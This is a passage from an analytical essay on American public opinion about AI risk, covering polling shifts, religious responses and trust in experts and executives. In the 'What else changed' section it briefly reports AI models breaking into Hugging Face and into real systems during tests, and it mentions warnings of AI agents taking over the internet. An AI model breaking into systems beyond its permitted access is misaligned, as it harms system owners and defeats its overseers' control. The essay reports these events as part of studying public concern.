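In 2023, conservatives were three points more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. By 2026, liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives, because liberals' concern had risen by 19 points while conservatives' concern had hardly changed.

Other measures suggest that the parties separated fairly recently. Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI since 2021, but by June 2025 the two were level, at 50% and 51%, in a Pew survey quoted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). That October, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". But in Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. In YouGov's poll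 of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious.

Most Republicans are worried about AI, but less intensely than Democrats. In Quinnipiac's poll, the parties differed by 21 points on "very concerned", but by only 11 when "somewhat concerned" was included, with 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans worried. Ortutay and Sanders likewise found that most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control, while about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

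Republicans may have moved away from Democrats on this question during the year. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In September, AP-NORC found a gap of around 25 points. The two questions came from different pollsters, so the exact change means little, but a fivefold difference is hard to explain by wording alone.

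Party loyalty is the obvious explanation. Trump opposes a slowdown, partly because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and voters often adopt the positions of leaders they support. Liberals may also have become more suspicious of AI as its promoters grew closer to his administration. Both explanations could hold even if nobody had read an apocalyptic text. If frightening warnings were enough to raise concern, conservatives should have become more worried too, since their news outlets had, if anything, written about extinction slightly more often than liberal ones in 2022–2024. Part of the reason they did not may be who gave the warnings. Citing Musk, Altman and Amodei had already failed to convince conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups.

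### What else changed

In July, two months before Coxon resigned, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which gave people worried about AI a real event to point to. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had broken into real systems in three incidents during tests. Protesters marched in San Francisco on 11 July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race" (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*).

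Coxon told *Wired* that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had helped spur him to speak out, so the incidents and the warnings can't be treated as separate causes of public concern. Someone who became afraid in September may have been reacting to the break-ins, to Coxon's account of them or to both.

People also framed the same incidents differently. Hall describes how Coxon and Hubinger saw early signs of a possible catastrophe, while some security experts saw a faster version of a familiar problem. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits argued that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start, though he acknowledged that alignment looked harder than his own work. Anthropic's framing also changed. In July it described its incidents mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it focused on its models' biased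 reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic had investigated further by then, so readers of the second account had more evidence as well as a different description.

Fear for jobs grew over the same period. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in the year to March 2026. The share of employed people concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Young adults, whose worry was rising in Pew's surveys, were especially pessimistic: 81% of Generation Z expected fewer jobs. When pollsters ask whether AI will do more harm than good, the answers combine all of these worries.

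Concern about losing work to AI is hard to separate from concern shaped by apocalyptic stories, as one AP-NORC respondent shows. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody, and said "People relate to that". A poll would record that he was concerned, but not how much of his concern came from the trucks and how much from the film.

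The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic also rose, from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. This growing use may be another reason for the growing concern. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, because frequent users may simply follow the news about AI more closely.

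Separating these causes would require a poll that asked the same people the same question in June, August and late September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) comes fairly close to providing the June results. It asked more than 1,300 adults a set of questions about AI in February and March and repeated the questions in June and July. Another wave could show how far opinion has moved since then, but a single wave after September would not separate the effect of the July break-ins from that of the warnings.

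### Believing it and ranking it sixth

In The Argument's figures, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% of voters held the belief and gave AI priority, apparently a minority of those who prioritized AI. The other 4% or so did not think extinction likely, so they must mostly have had other reasons for giving AI priority.

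Some of the 27% were probably answering casually, but others may sincerely expect everyone to die and still rank AI below issues such as the price of food. A question about the top two issues would miss a believer who put AI third. Others may feel helpless, like Theusch, who said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Low salience does mean that a belief has had little testing. A voter who seldom thinks about AI has not argued about it with friends or noticed which side their party is on, so their answer may depend heavily on the wording of the question and may change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. There is a hint of this for AI in the same survey. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for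 software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to it.

The September warnings may have changed how much people thought about AI more than what they believed about it. Repeating The Argument's question on top issues would test this directly. Even voters who now rank AI first have trouble acting on that concern, because about four in ten Americans trust neither party to handle the issue. Local disputes over data centres offer a clearer choice. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans opposed having a data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of opponents cited electricity costs as one reason. By October, data centres were a prominent issue in major midterm races, so people could vote on AI because of electricity costs, whatever they believed about catastrophic risk.

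## How do religious beliefs and religious leaders change the response?

Many people already expect the world to end, and about a third of Americans think it will happen in their lifetime. The end they expect may have nothing to do with machines, and they may not see it as bad news, for example if they believe that Christ will return and put the world right. A warning that AI could end the world might therefore affect them very differently from people who have no such expectation.

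### Who ends the world, and would that be bad?

The figure of a third comes from Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. In six earlier pilot studies with 2,079 people, they had developed a questionnaire that measures five beliefs about the end of the world:

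1. how soon it will come
2. whether humans will cause it
3. whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
4. how much influence the respondent personally has over it
5. whether it will ultimately be good or bad

In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that some people use "the end" to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the physical destruction of the Earth. Beliefs about the roles of humans and God in the end are measured on separate scales, so a person can think that both will play a part. Most participants of every religion, and most with no religion, thought that humans would play a part.

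Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological category covered AI and disinformation. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the extreme actions included spending 10% of America's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

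People who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe and supported more extreme action. People who thought God would cause it were less willing to support such action. Those who felt they had some personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic interventions. Together, these beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, which is a lot for a survey of this kind. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that these patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

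The study randomly assigned which risk people considered, but not their beliefs about the end of the world, so it can't show that these beliefs cause the reactions. For two of the beliefs, the influence could easily run the other way, since someone who reads a lot about AI and pandemics may conclude that the end is near and that humans will cause it. This is less likely for the belief that God will end the world, since most people who hold it probably learned it long before they had any opinion about AI.

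The study also provides less evidence about AI than its subject suggests. When Billet and colleagues publicised it, they combined the results for the five kinds of risk. Only about 280 people would have considered technological risk, too few for a useful comparison of six religious groups, and some of them may have been thinking mainly of disinformation.

People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more tolerant of global risks, but they also supported more extreme action against them, which puzzled the researchers. Billet suggested to DW that people who expect a utopia, and believe they have a part to play in bringing it about, can bear threats that distress others. This may explain their tolerance, but not their support for drastic measures.

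The choice of measures might affect the results. Martial law and the overthrow of the government are odd ways to prevent a disaster, and a person who wants the present order to end could support them for that reason alone. Adjusting for fundamentalism and conspiracy beliefs doesn't fully rule this out, because a person can long for a new world without being a fundamentalist or believing in conspiracies.

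The tolerance result may also apply to salvation framings of AI, which promise a good ending too. If it does, someone who expects AI to bring about a utopia may accept a high risk of disaster without thinking the risk is small. PsyPost describes some related evidence from five studies, in which people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios than people who did not. The researcher, Lifshin, thinks the belief protects them psychologically.

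### Is God in control, or are we?

Experiments can test whether a religious belief affects concern, and the best example comes from climate change. In 2017 the Republican congressman Tim Walberg told a town hall meeting that God is much bigger than us and that "if there's a real problem, he can take care of it". Kane and Perry (2024), in *Belief in divine (versus human) control of earth affects perceived threat*, studied the effect of this belief. In a national survey of 5,321 Americans, those who agreed that "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth" were less concerned about climate change, even after adjustment for politics and other religious characteristics.

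Kane and Perry then ran an experiment with more than 3,300 American adults. One group read a made-up article reporting a consensus among religious scholars that God, not humanity, controls the Earth's future. Another read a nearly identical article that put humanity in control, and a third read nothing. Compared with people who read that humans were in control, those who read that God was in control were less likely to call climate change a major problem, to think it required new policies, and to request information about it from a government science agency. The last measure is especially useful because it records behavior and not just opinion.

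The researchers' own summary, Springer Nature Communities' *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, has a slightly misleading title, because it reports that the message about human control had the stronger influence. The gap between the two groups therefore came at least as much from that message raising concern as from the message about God's control lowering it.

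A person who is sure that God would not let humans destroy the Earth has a reason to doubt that a machine built by humans could kill everyone. The message that humans are in control may affect views of AI differently from views of climate change, where it means that humans are responsible for the damage and able to stop it. Because the main fear about AI is that humans will lose control, the same message could be reassuring. No published experiment seems to have tested messages about divine or human control with AI.

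Party politics makes the survey evidence harder to interpret. Pew Research Center (2022) found that party, not religion, was the main driver of American opinion on climate change, and that highly religious Americans were less concerned largely because they were more often Republicans, though some said God was in control of the climate. In *An (Un)Holy Trinity*, a study of climate distress in 1,153 people, believers in God were less distressed than others on most measures, but the differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for left–right politics. Djupe and Burge (2023), in *Divine Attribution?*, conclude that earlier reports of religious effects on climate attitudes were "not wrong, but overstated", because they left out people's secular beliefs.

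These findings don't contradict Kane and Perry's experiment, because random assignment spreads Republicans and Democrats evenly across the groups. But they suggest that simply comparing religious and secular Americans' views on AI would mostly reflect party differences, especially now that Democrats have become more worried than Republicans.

The content of a religious belief also matters, and one religion can support opposite views. Researchers at the University of Illinois found that Christians who believed God had told humans to care for the Earth were more concerned about climate change, while those who believed God had given humans free rein over the Earth were less concerned. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a study of climate attitudes in many countries, describes the evidence on the effect of apocalyptic beliefs as mixed.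 It cites a group of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a chance of renewal and not just as destruction.

### Are religious people more wary of AI?

Worldwide, views of AI do not divide simply along religious lines. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, which asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, but not by views on AI. The table shows the seven groups with a clearly religious or secular character.

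| Group | Favourable to AI, among those with a view |
|---|---|
| Secular, liberal about private life, less trusting of institutions | 62.2% |
| Religious, well resourced, active in associations | 60.7% |
| Religious mainstream, connected to institutions | 60.6% |
| Religious, strict on personal morality, in favour of redistribution | 60.3% |
| Moderately secular and open | 55.2% |
| Highly secular, liberal and cosmopolitan | 54.1% |
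| Religious and traditional about the family | 49.1% |

The group most favourable to AI is secular, the next three are religious, and so is the least favourable. Differences between the eleven groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in people's views, so knowing someone's group barely helps predict what they think of AI. The groups also change somewhat with the method used to form them. Optimism about science and technology in general was by far the best predictor, and it was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries.

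Flanders and Nungsari also grouped the countries, and the four they call religious-traditional (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) had the highest average share of people favourable to AI, at 65.7%. The most secular group, which includes Sweden, Japan and the United States, averaged 61.0%. However, more people in the religious-traditional countries had not heard of AI, and their views could change when they do.

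US surveys of Christians have produced conflicting results. The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public* reports an American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults in January 2024, which found practising Christians more sceptical of AI than the general public. Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth* covers a different survey, which found that practising Christians generally trusted AI more than non-practising ones did. Christians may have warmed to AI between the surveys, but the two findings also rest on different comparisons, and practising Christians could trust AI more than non-practising Christians do while still being more sceptical than the general public.

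Many of the worries in these surveys are about religion itself. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2025 survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month. Of these, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*. The figure was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest. The churchgoers split almost evenly, 44% to 43%, on whether pastors should use AI to help prepare sermons. In the survey on spiritual growth, 83% of practising Christians and 94% of pastors worried that AI could misinterpret Scripture.

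Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports late-2025 surveys by the Christian research firm Barna Group, in which most respondents worried that AI would replace God but used it anyway. This fear is quite different from the fear that AI will kill everyone. It seems closer to an objection to salvation framings, since a machine that offered eternal life would compete with the church. A pollster who asks Christians only whether AI concerns them will mix the two fears.

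Religious belief may matter more when the question is about AI that could have a mind. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public about AI that might one day have subjective experiences. Among the public, more religious people were more likely to support regulating such systems now and to support banning them. Among AI researchers, more religious people were more likely to want governments to encourage their development. Religious researchers have chosen to build AI, so they may not be typical of religious people, but the contrast makes it hard to say that religious belief by itself leads people to favour regulation.

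Palm and colleagues cite 2023 research suggesting that exposure to automation may weaken religious belief, because machines give people abilities that once seemed superhuman. If so, any link between faith and wariness of AI could exist partly because heavy AI users become less religious.

### The pope and the Tower of Babel

The most prominent religious statement on AI is *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, or formal letter of teaching. The stated subject of the book-length letter is "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence" (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

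Pope Leo warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, the biblical story in which people try to build a tower to heaven and God confuses their language and scatters them. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he fears a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and reduces people to data points. He calls for regulation and rejects the idea that technology can bring salvation. He also wants the world to "disarm" AI, according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

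This is a religious framing but not an apocalyptic one in the sense defined earlier. The story of Babel has no deadline or final judgement, and everyone survives. The framing is a warning about pride and power, and about what AI might do to people who go on living with it, so it has more in common with worries about surveillance and misinformation than with the 2023 extinction statement. Catholic experts interviewed for the National Catholic Register's *'A Hopeful Document'* praised Leo for judging AI by long-standing principles of Catholic social teaching, including the common good and subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong at the most local level able to handle them.

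Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch. Critics who think AI companies use ethical debates to their own advantage might find his presence awkward. But the Vatican had been talking with technology executives for nearly a decade, in meetings called the Minerva Dialogues, so its interest in the subject began long before AI became a common worry.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and of the data and surveillance company Palantir, uses much more apocalyptic language, but to oppose regulation. In autumn 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, an enemy of Christ whose rise, in Christian tradition, marks the beginning of the end times. According to Michaelson's *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, tickets cost $200 and phones were forbidden, but recordings leaked to the press. Thiel has since taken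 the lectures to Paris, Rome and Nashville, and has co-written two essays on the theme for the journal *First Things*, according to Fortune (2026).

Thiel argues, roughly, that modern technology has made people afraid of catastrophes, including nuclear war and runaway AI, and that frightened people will give power to anyone who promises to keep them safe. But in his view, a dangerous technology can be stopped for good only if it is stopped everywhere, which would take a world government. Such a government would end technological progress and individual freedom, and nobody could escape it. Thiel therefore thinks that today's Antichrist would come to power by promising to hold science back, whereas the Antichrist of earlier centuries might have looked like a mad scientist.

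Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) finds the lectures "surprisingly libertarian" because they mainly target government overreach and a one-world state. In a 2024 interview for Conversations with Tyler, Thiel had already discussed the katechon, a biblical term for whatever holds the Antichrist back, and an existential risk he thinks people overlook.

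Without the theology, the argument is a serious one. A permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe as defined here, because humanity would lose most of its future. Thiel is weighing one such risk against another, and Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, defends the lectures as a way of applying old models to new problems. (Lonsdale has known Thiel for almost 25 years and is a friend.)

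The weak step in Thiel's argument is from regulation to world government. Countries have regulated medicines and aircraft for decades, and have coordinated some of those rules by treaty, without merging into one state. A law requiring companies to test their models before release would be similar. Thiel's argument is stronger against the kind of worldwide ban on superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because somebody would have to enforce it in every country, including unwilling ones. The argument fits Leo's position poorly, because the principle of subsidiarity opposes concentrating power at the top.

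In Nashville, on 28 September and 5 October 2026, Thiel said that Pope Leo and former President Obama were both using AI's unpopularity to make themselves more popular. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports the remarks from recordings that Politico obtained. Thiel also said that Leo had wanted to distract people from the church's child sex abuse scandals, and that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had "brainwashed" many people who work on AI. Thiel's critics point out that his Antichrist closely resembles anyone who would put rules on his own companies. Neither side's accusations bear on whether regulating AI is wise, and the Vatican's long-running talks with technology companies count against Thiel's claim about the pope.

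Thiel's lectures also complicate the idea that apocalyptic framing leads to regulation, because the effect depends on who or what the villain is. Fear gives listeners a reason to want controls on AI when the villain is a machine, but a reason to oppose regulators when the villain is a regulator. Thiel wants people to resist the Antichrist rather than wait for God to deal with him, although the survey by Billet and colleagues might suggest that his use of prophecy would make him passive.

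### Did either man change anyone's mind?

No published poll seems to show that the encyclical or the lectures changed what Catholics, evangelicals or anyone else think about AI. Existing polls either were taken too early to measure this or asked about something else.

Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) describes a survey from March, two months before the encyclical, in which many Catholics already thought AI should serve people and not replace them. ACS Technologies, which ran the survey, sells software to churches. In Beecher Local's *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026), Jason Husser, the director of the Elon University Poll, made a similar point about the wider public. His April poll had found strong support in North Carolina for teaching human skills such as empathy and for limiting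 AI in schools. Leo was therefore partly telling people what they already believed, and a later poll in which Catholics agree with him would not show that he persuaded them.

Leo is at least well placed to persuade Catholics. A Pew Research Center survey that began the day after the encyclical came out found that 78% of American Catholics viewed him favourably, down from 84% the previous summer. Baptist News Global reports Public Religion Research Institute figures showing that 75% of white Catholics view him favourably, compared with 61% of white mainline Protestants and 41% of white evangelicals. Thiel has lectured behind closed doors, and most people who know his argument probably learned it from journalists who found it strange. That may limit his appeal to evangelicals, who might otherwise be his natural audience because they scored highest among Christians on belief that the world's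 end is near and will come from God.

Experience with climate change suggests that even a popular pope may have a limited effect. American Catholics liked Pope Francis about as much in his last years as they now like Leo, and in 2023 he published a second major appeal on the climate. Inside Climate News' *Religious Leaders May Be Key to Breaking Climate Action Gridlock, Poll Suggests* reports that at about that time just 44% of American Catholics believed in human-caused climate change, while 29% attributed the warming to natural patterns and 13% didn't think the Earth was warming. The 44% might have been lower without Francis. But Catholics were already divided along party lines when he made his appeal, whereas the parties had only recently begun to separate on AI when Leo published his encyclical.

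## Do doom and hype cost experts the public's trust?

Pope Leo speaks to an audience that mostly likes him, but in the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. One poll can't show whether trust has fallen, or why. These leaders have made some of the most extreme warnings and promises about AI, which may contribute to the distrust, but people can also distrust technology executives because of their wealth, their power or the price of electricity.

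### Trust in whom?

People can distrust a chief executive and still like the company's chatbot. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October, up from 42% a month earlier, while the share with an unfavourable view fell from 51% to 45%. If the September warnings turned people against the technology, the effect had faded by October or was too small to show in the poll. Some people may even trust AI too readily. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on public trust in science, cites research by Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari which found that people who understood little about how AI systems work were markedly more likely than others to change a decision to match an AI's output, often against the stated views of experts.

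Many Americans distrust the government too. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey that asked 2,980 Americans whom they trusted to act in society's interest on data centres. In it, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies at all, and 59% said the same of the national government. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

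The public trusts scientists in general much more. In October 2024, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them, according to a Pew survey cited in Brewminate's *Public trust in science is rising*. A year earlier, the figure was 73%.

The public views AI scientists less favourably than other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to rate different kinds of scientists on 13 statements, from 1 to 5, with higher scores being more favourable.

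| What people rated | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Lack of bias in their field | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans thought AI scientists were nearly as competent as other scientists but considerably less trustworthy. Their main doubts were about AI scientists' motives and the consequences of their work. Political leaning explains little of this distrust. Liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.28 points in their overall view of AI scientists, compared with 1.32 points for climate scientists.

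It is harder to say whether alarming news contributed. People's media habits and ideology together accounted for about 7% of the variation in their views of AI scientists, compared with 49% for climate scientists. If doom stories in particular outlets had caused the distrust, media habits would probably matter more, but this measure would not show the effect of stories that every outlet carried. The ratings also did not change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the distrust is more than a passing panic about a new technology. They may be right, but one year is a short time to judge from, and it ended well before the warnings of 2026.

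The public may also distinguish between an organisation's leaders and its staff. On health, Americans have more confidence in career scientists than in the heads of government agencies, according to FMLink's *Survey shows need to rebuild trust in evidence-based health information* (2026). If the same holds for AI, people may trust a warning from a researcher such as Evan Hubinger more than the same warning from his chief executive.

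### When the date passes

Dario Amodei warned that AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, which would be March 2027. If nothing happens by then, he won't have been wrong, because he said "could" and gave the earliest date. Hubinger's odds of more than 10% within a decade are also compatible with nothing happening, but people may well remember both as failed prophecies.

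Engineers know this problem from alarm systems. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, because missing a real emergency is much worse than a false alarm. Most of the alarms then turn out to be false, and operators start to respond slowly or not at all. The same reasoning applies to warnings about extinction. A 10% chance of everyone dying is worth a warning, but even if the 10% is exactly right, nine out of ten such warnings will not be followed by extinction.

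Evidence that false alarms make people stop listening is mixed, even in simple settings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes some simulator studies in which drivers obeyed a collision warning less when it gave more false alarms, and others in which they obeyed it about equally either way. In the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings.

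Volcano forecasting is a closer comparison, since experts have to ask the public to act on an uncertain forecast. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes the evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976–77. The expected eruption never came, but later assessments still judged the evacuation justified. By contrast, the failures to warn before the disasters at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. People lose patience fastest when they take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction, so the paper suggests presenting alerts as levels of risk, as fire services do. It adds that being open about uncertainty can help forecasters stay credible when a forecast proves imperfect.

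An apocalyptic framing with a deadline does nearly the opposite, and an extinction statement without a date seems safer for its signatories' reputations. The comparison with volcanologists is limited, though, because they have a record of real eruptions, and survivors can criticise them if they fail to predict one.

Nobody seems to have tested whether failed predictions about AI reduce trust in the people who made them. Some indirect evidence suggests that the public hasn't stopped listening. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. If the public had stopped listening after more than a decade of prominent warnings,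 this share probably wouldn't have risen so much, unless people were responding only to the break-ins and to fears about jobs.

### Cures that don't arrive

Scientists were overstating their results long before the current boom in AI. *Below the Surface* cites a study by Sumner and colleagues of 462 university press releases about biomedical research. A third or more exaggerated the underlying paper's causal claims, its advice to readers or its relevance to humans. Journalists mostly repeated the exaggerations.

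The paper argues that "hype spends down public trust" and leaves people disappointed with science as a whole. This is plausible, but the press-release study measured exaggeration, not trust. Promotional words such as "novel" and "unprecedented" have become much more common in research papers over recent decades, so if hype damaged trust quickly, confidence in scientists should be low by now. Pew's 76% doesn't look like a collapse. The damage may be slower. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perception of scientists’ credibility slips* (2024) reports that scientists' perceived competence and trustworthiness declined somewhat between 2023 and 2024, though it doesn't connect the decline with hype.

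Noticing hype may not calm people down either. In *Where Risk Travels*, Yao and Xi (2026) surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about "hallucinations", the false statements that AI systems present as fact. Users who perceived more hallucinations tended to see more media hype. Those who saw more hype tended to consider AI riskier and to be more willing to share information about it, but they were no more likely to verify what AI told them. The survey can't show cause and effect.

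### Experts who disagree

A person who hears one scientist predict extinction and another call it science fiction may conclude that neither knows. Experts disagree about AI, including about what to worry about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of them. Random selection would have given each risk about 12.5%.

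Many AI researchers also don't share the fears of their best-known colleagues. University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not".

The public is more inclined than experts to expect the worst. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, mostly in Germany, to rate 71 things AI might do within ten years. The table gives their average likelihood ratings for five of these, on a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100.

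| In ten years, AI... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 |
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +90.5 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +13.0 | +66.7 |
| improves our health | +19.7 | +69.3 |

Across all 71 scenarios, the public rated risk at 34.7 on average and the experts rated it at 19.3, on a similar scale. The public also gave risk more weight when judging whether a development would be good or bad overall. Benefits counted about twice as much as risks for the public and about three times as much for the experts.

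But the experts thought crime and favouritism much more likely than the public did. The public's estimates exceeded the experts' most for AI destroying humanity, making people lonely and escaping human control.

The expert figures are rough. Each participant rated only 15 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one, and more than half of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, not as experts. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, points out that the survey dates mainly from early 2023. AI has changed a lot since then, and the academics' views may have too. The academics also weren't the people inside AI companies who have since given the most alarming warnings.

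Experts and the public can disagree about AI without being in conflict over policy. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm for AI, but both worried about too little regulation.

Kasperson and colleagues suspected in 1988 that people who see scientists argue infer that the hazard is poorly understood. If that had happened with AI, people should doubt AI scientists' competence most, but competence was where AI scientists came closest to other scientists on the measures in the first table. The pattern fits suspicion about motives better, though an experiment that showed some people a dispute and others a consensus would be much better evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar design, randomly giving AI experts one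 of three warnings about advanced technology or a neutral magazine article, but it tested the experts' own reactions, not the public's.

The public may also see a few vivid speakers as representative of a whole field. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions of scientists* notes that Americans know scientists mainly from news and entertainment, and that surveys have found many cannot name a living scientist. The people Americans see discussing AI are often company heads with something to sell.

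### Is doom a sales pitch?

Critics accuse AI companies of warning about extinction out of self-interest. Some argue that the warnings serve as advertising, because a machine that might take over the world must be extraordinarily powerful and therefore worth investing in. Others argue that companies that ask for regulation can help write the rules, perhaps so that they burden smaller rivals.

If doom warnings are meant as advertising, they risk scaring customers away. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Critics can answer that the warnings are aimed at investors, who may take them as a sign of the technology's power rather than its danger. But most heads of the largest technology companies have dismissed the risk or played it down, which would be surprising if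 doom sold so well.

Many of the people who warn about AI also have little to gain from doing so. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence, which would go against the companies' interests. Sam Altman gave his 2015 warning ten months before he had an AI company to promote.

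This reply is effective against the claim that the industry invented the fear of extinction, but less effective in defending the company heads. Altman's warning came before OpenAI, but it became part of the case for founding the company. A slowdown that all companies accept would keep today's leading companies ahead. People who resign can still gain attention, book sales or donations. A sincere executive can also be self-interested, and may find the warnings that help the company easiest to give.

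The public suspected the companies' motives well before 2026. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 survey in which Americans leaned towards doubting that the creators of large language models put safety over profits. The average answer was 3.19 on a scale where 1 meant no, 4 not sure and 7 yes.

There is hardly any direct evidence that doom talk adds to this suspicion. The company heads' warnings left conservatives in Engagious's focus groups unmoved, and readers in Hou and colleagues' study lost some confidence in safety testing. Neither result measures trust in the person giving the warning. No published experiment seems to have compared how much people trust a chief executive, an academic and someone who has just resigned when each gives the same warning.

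### Who wants rules

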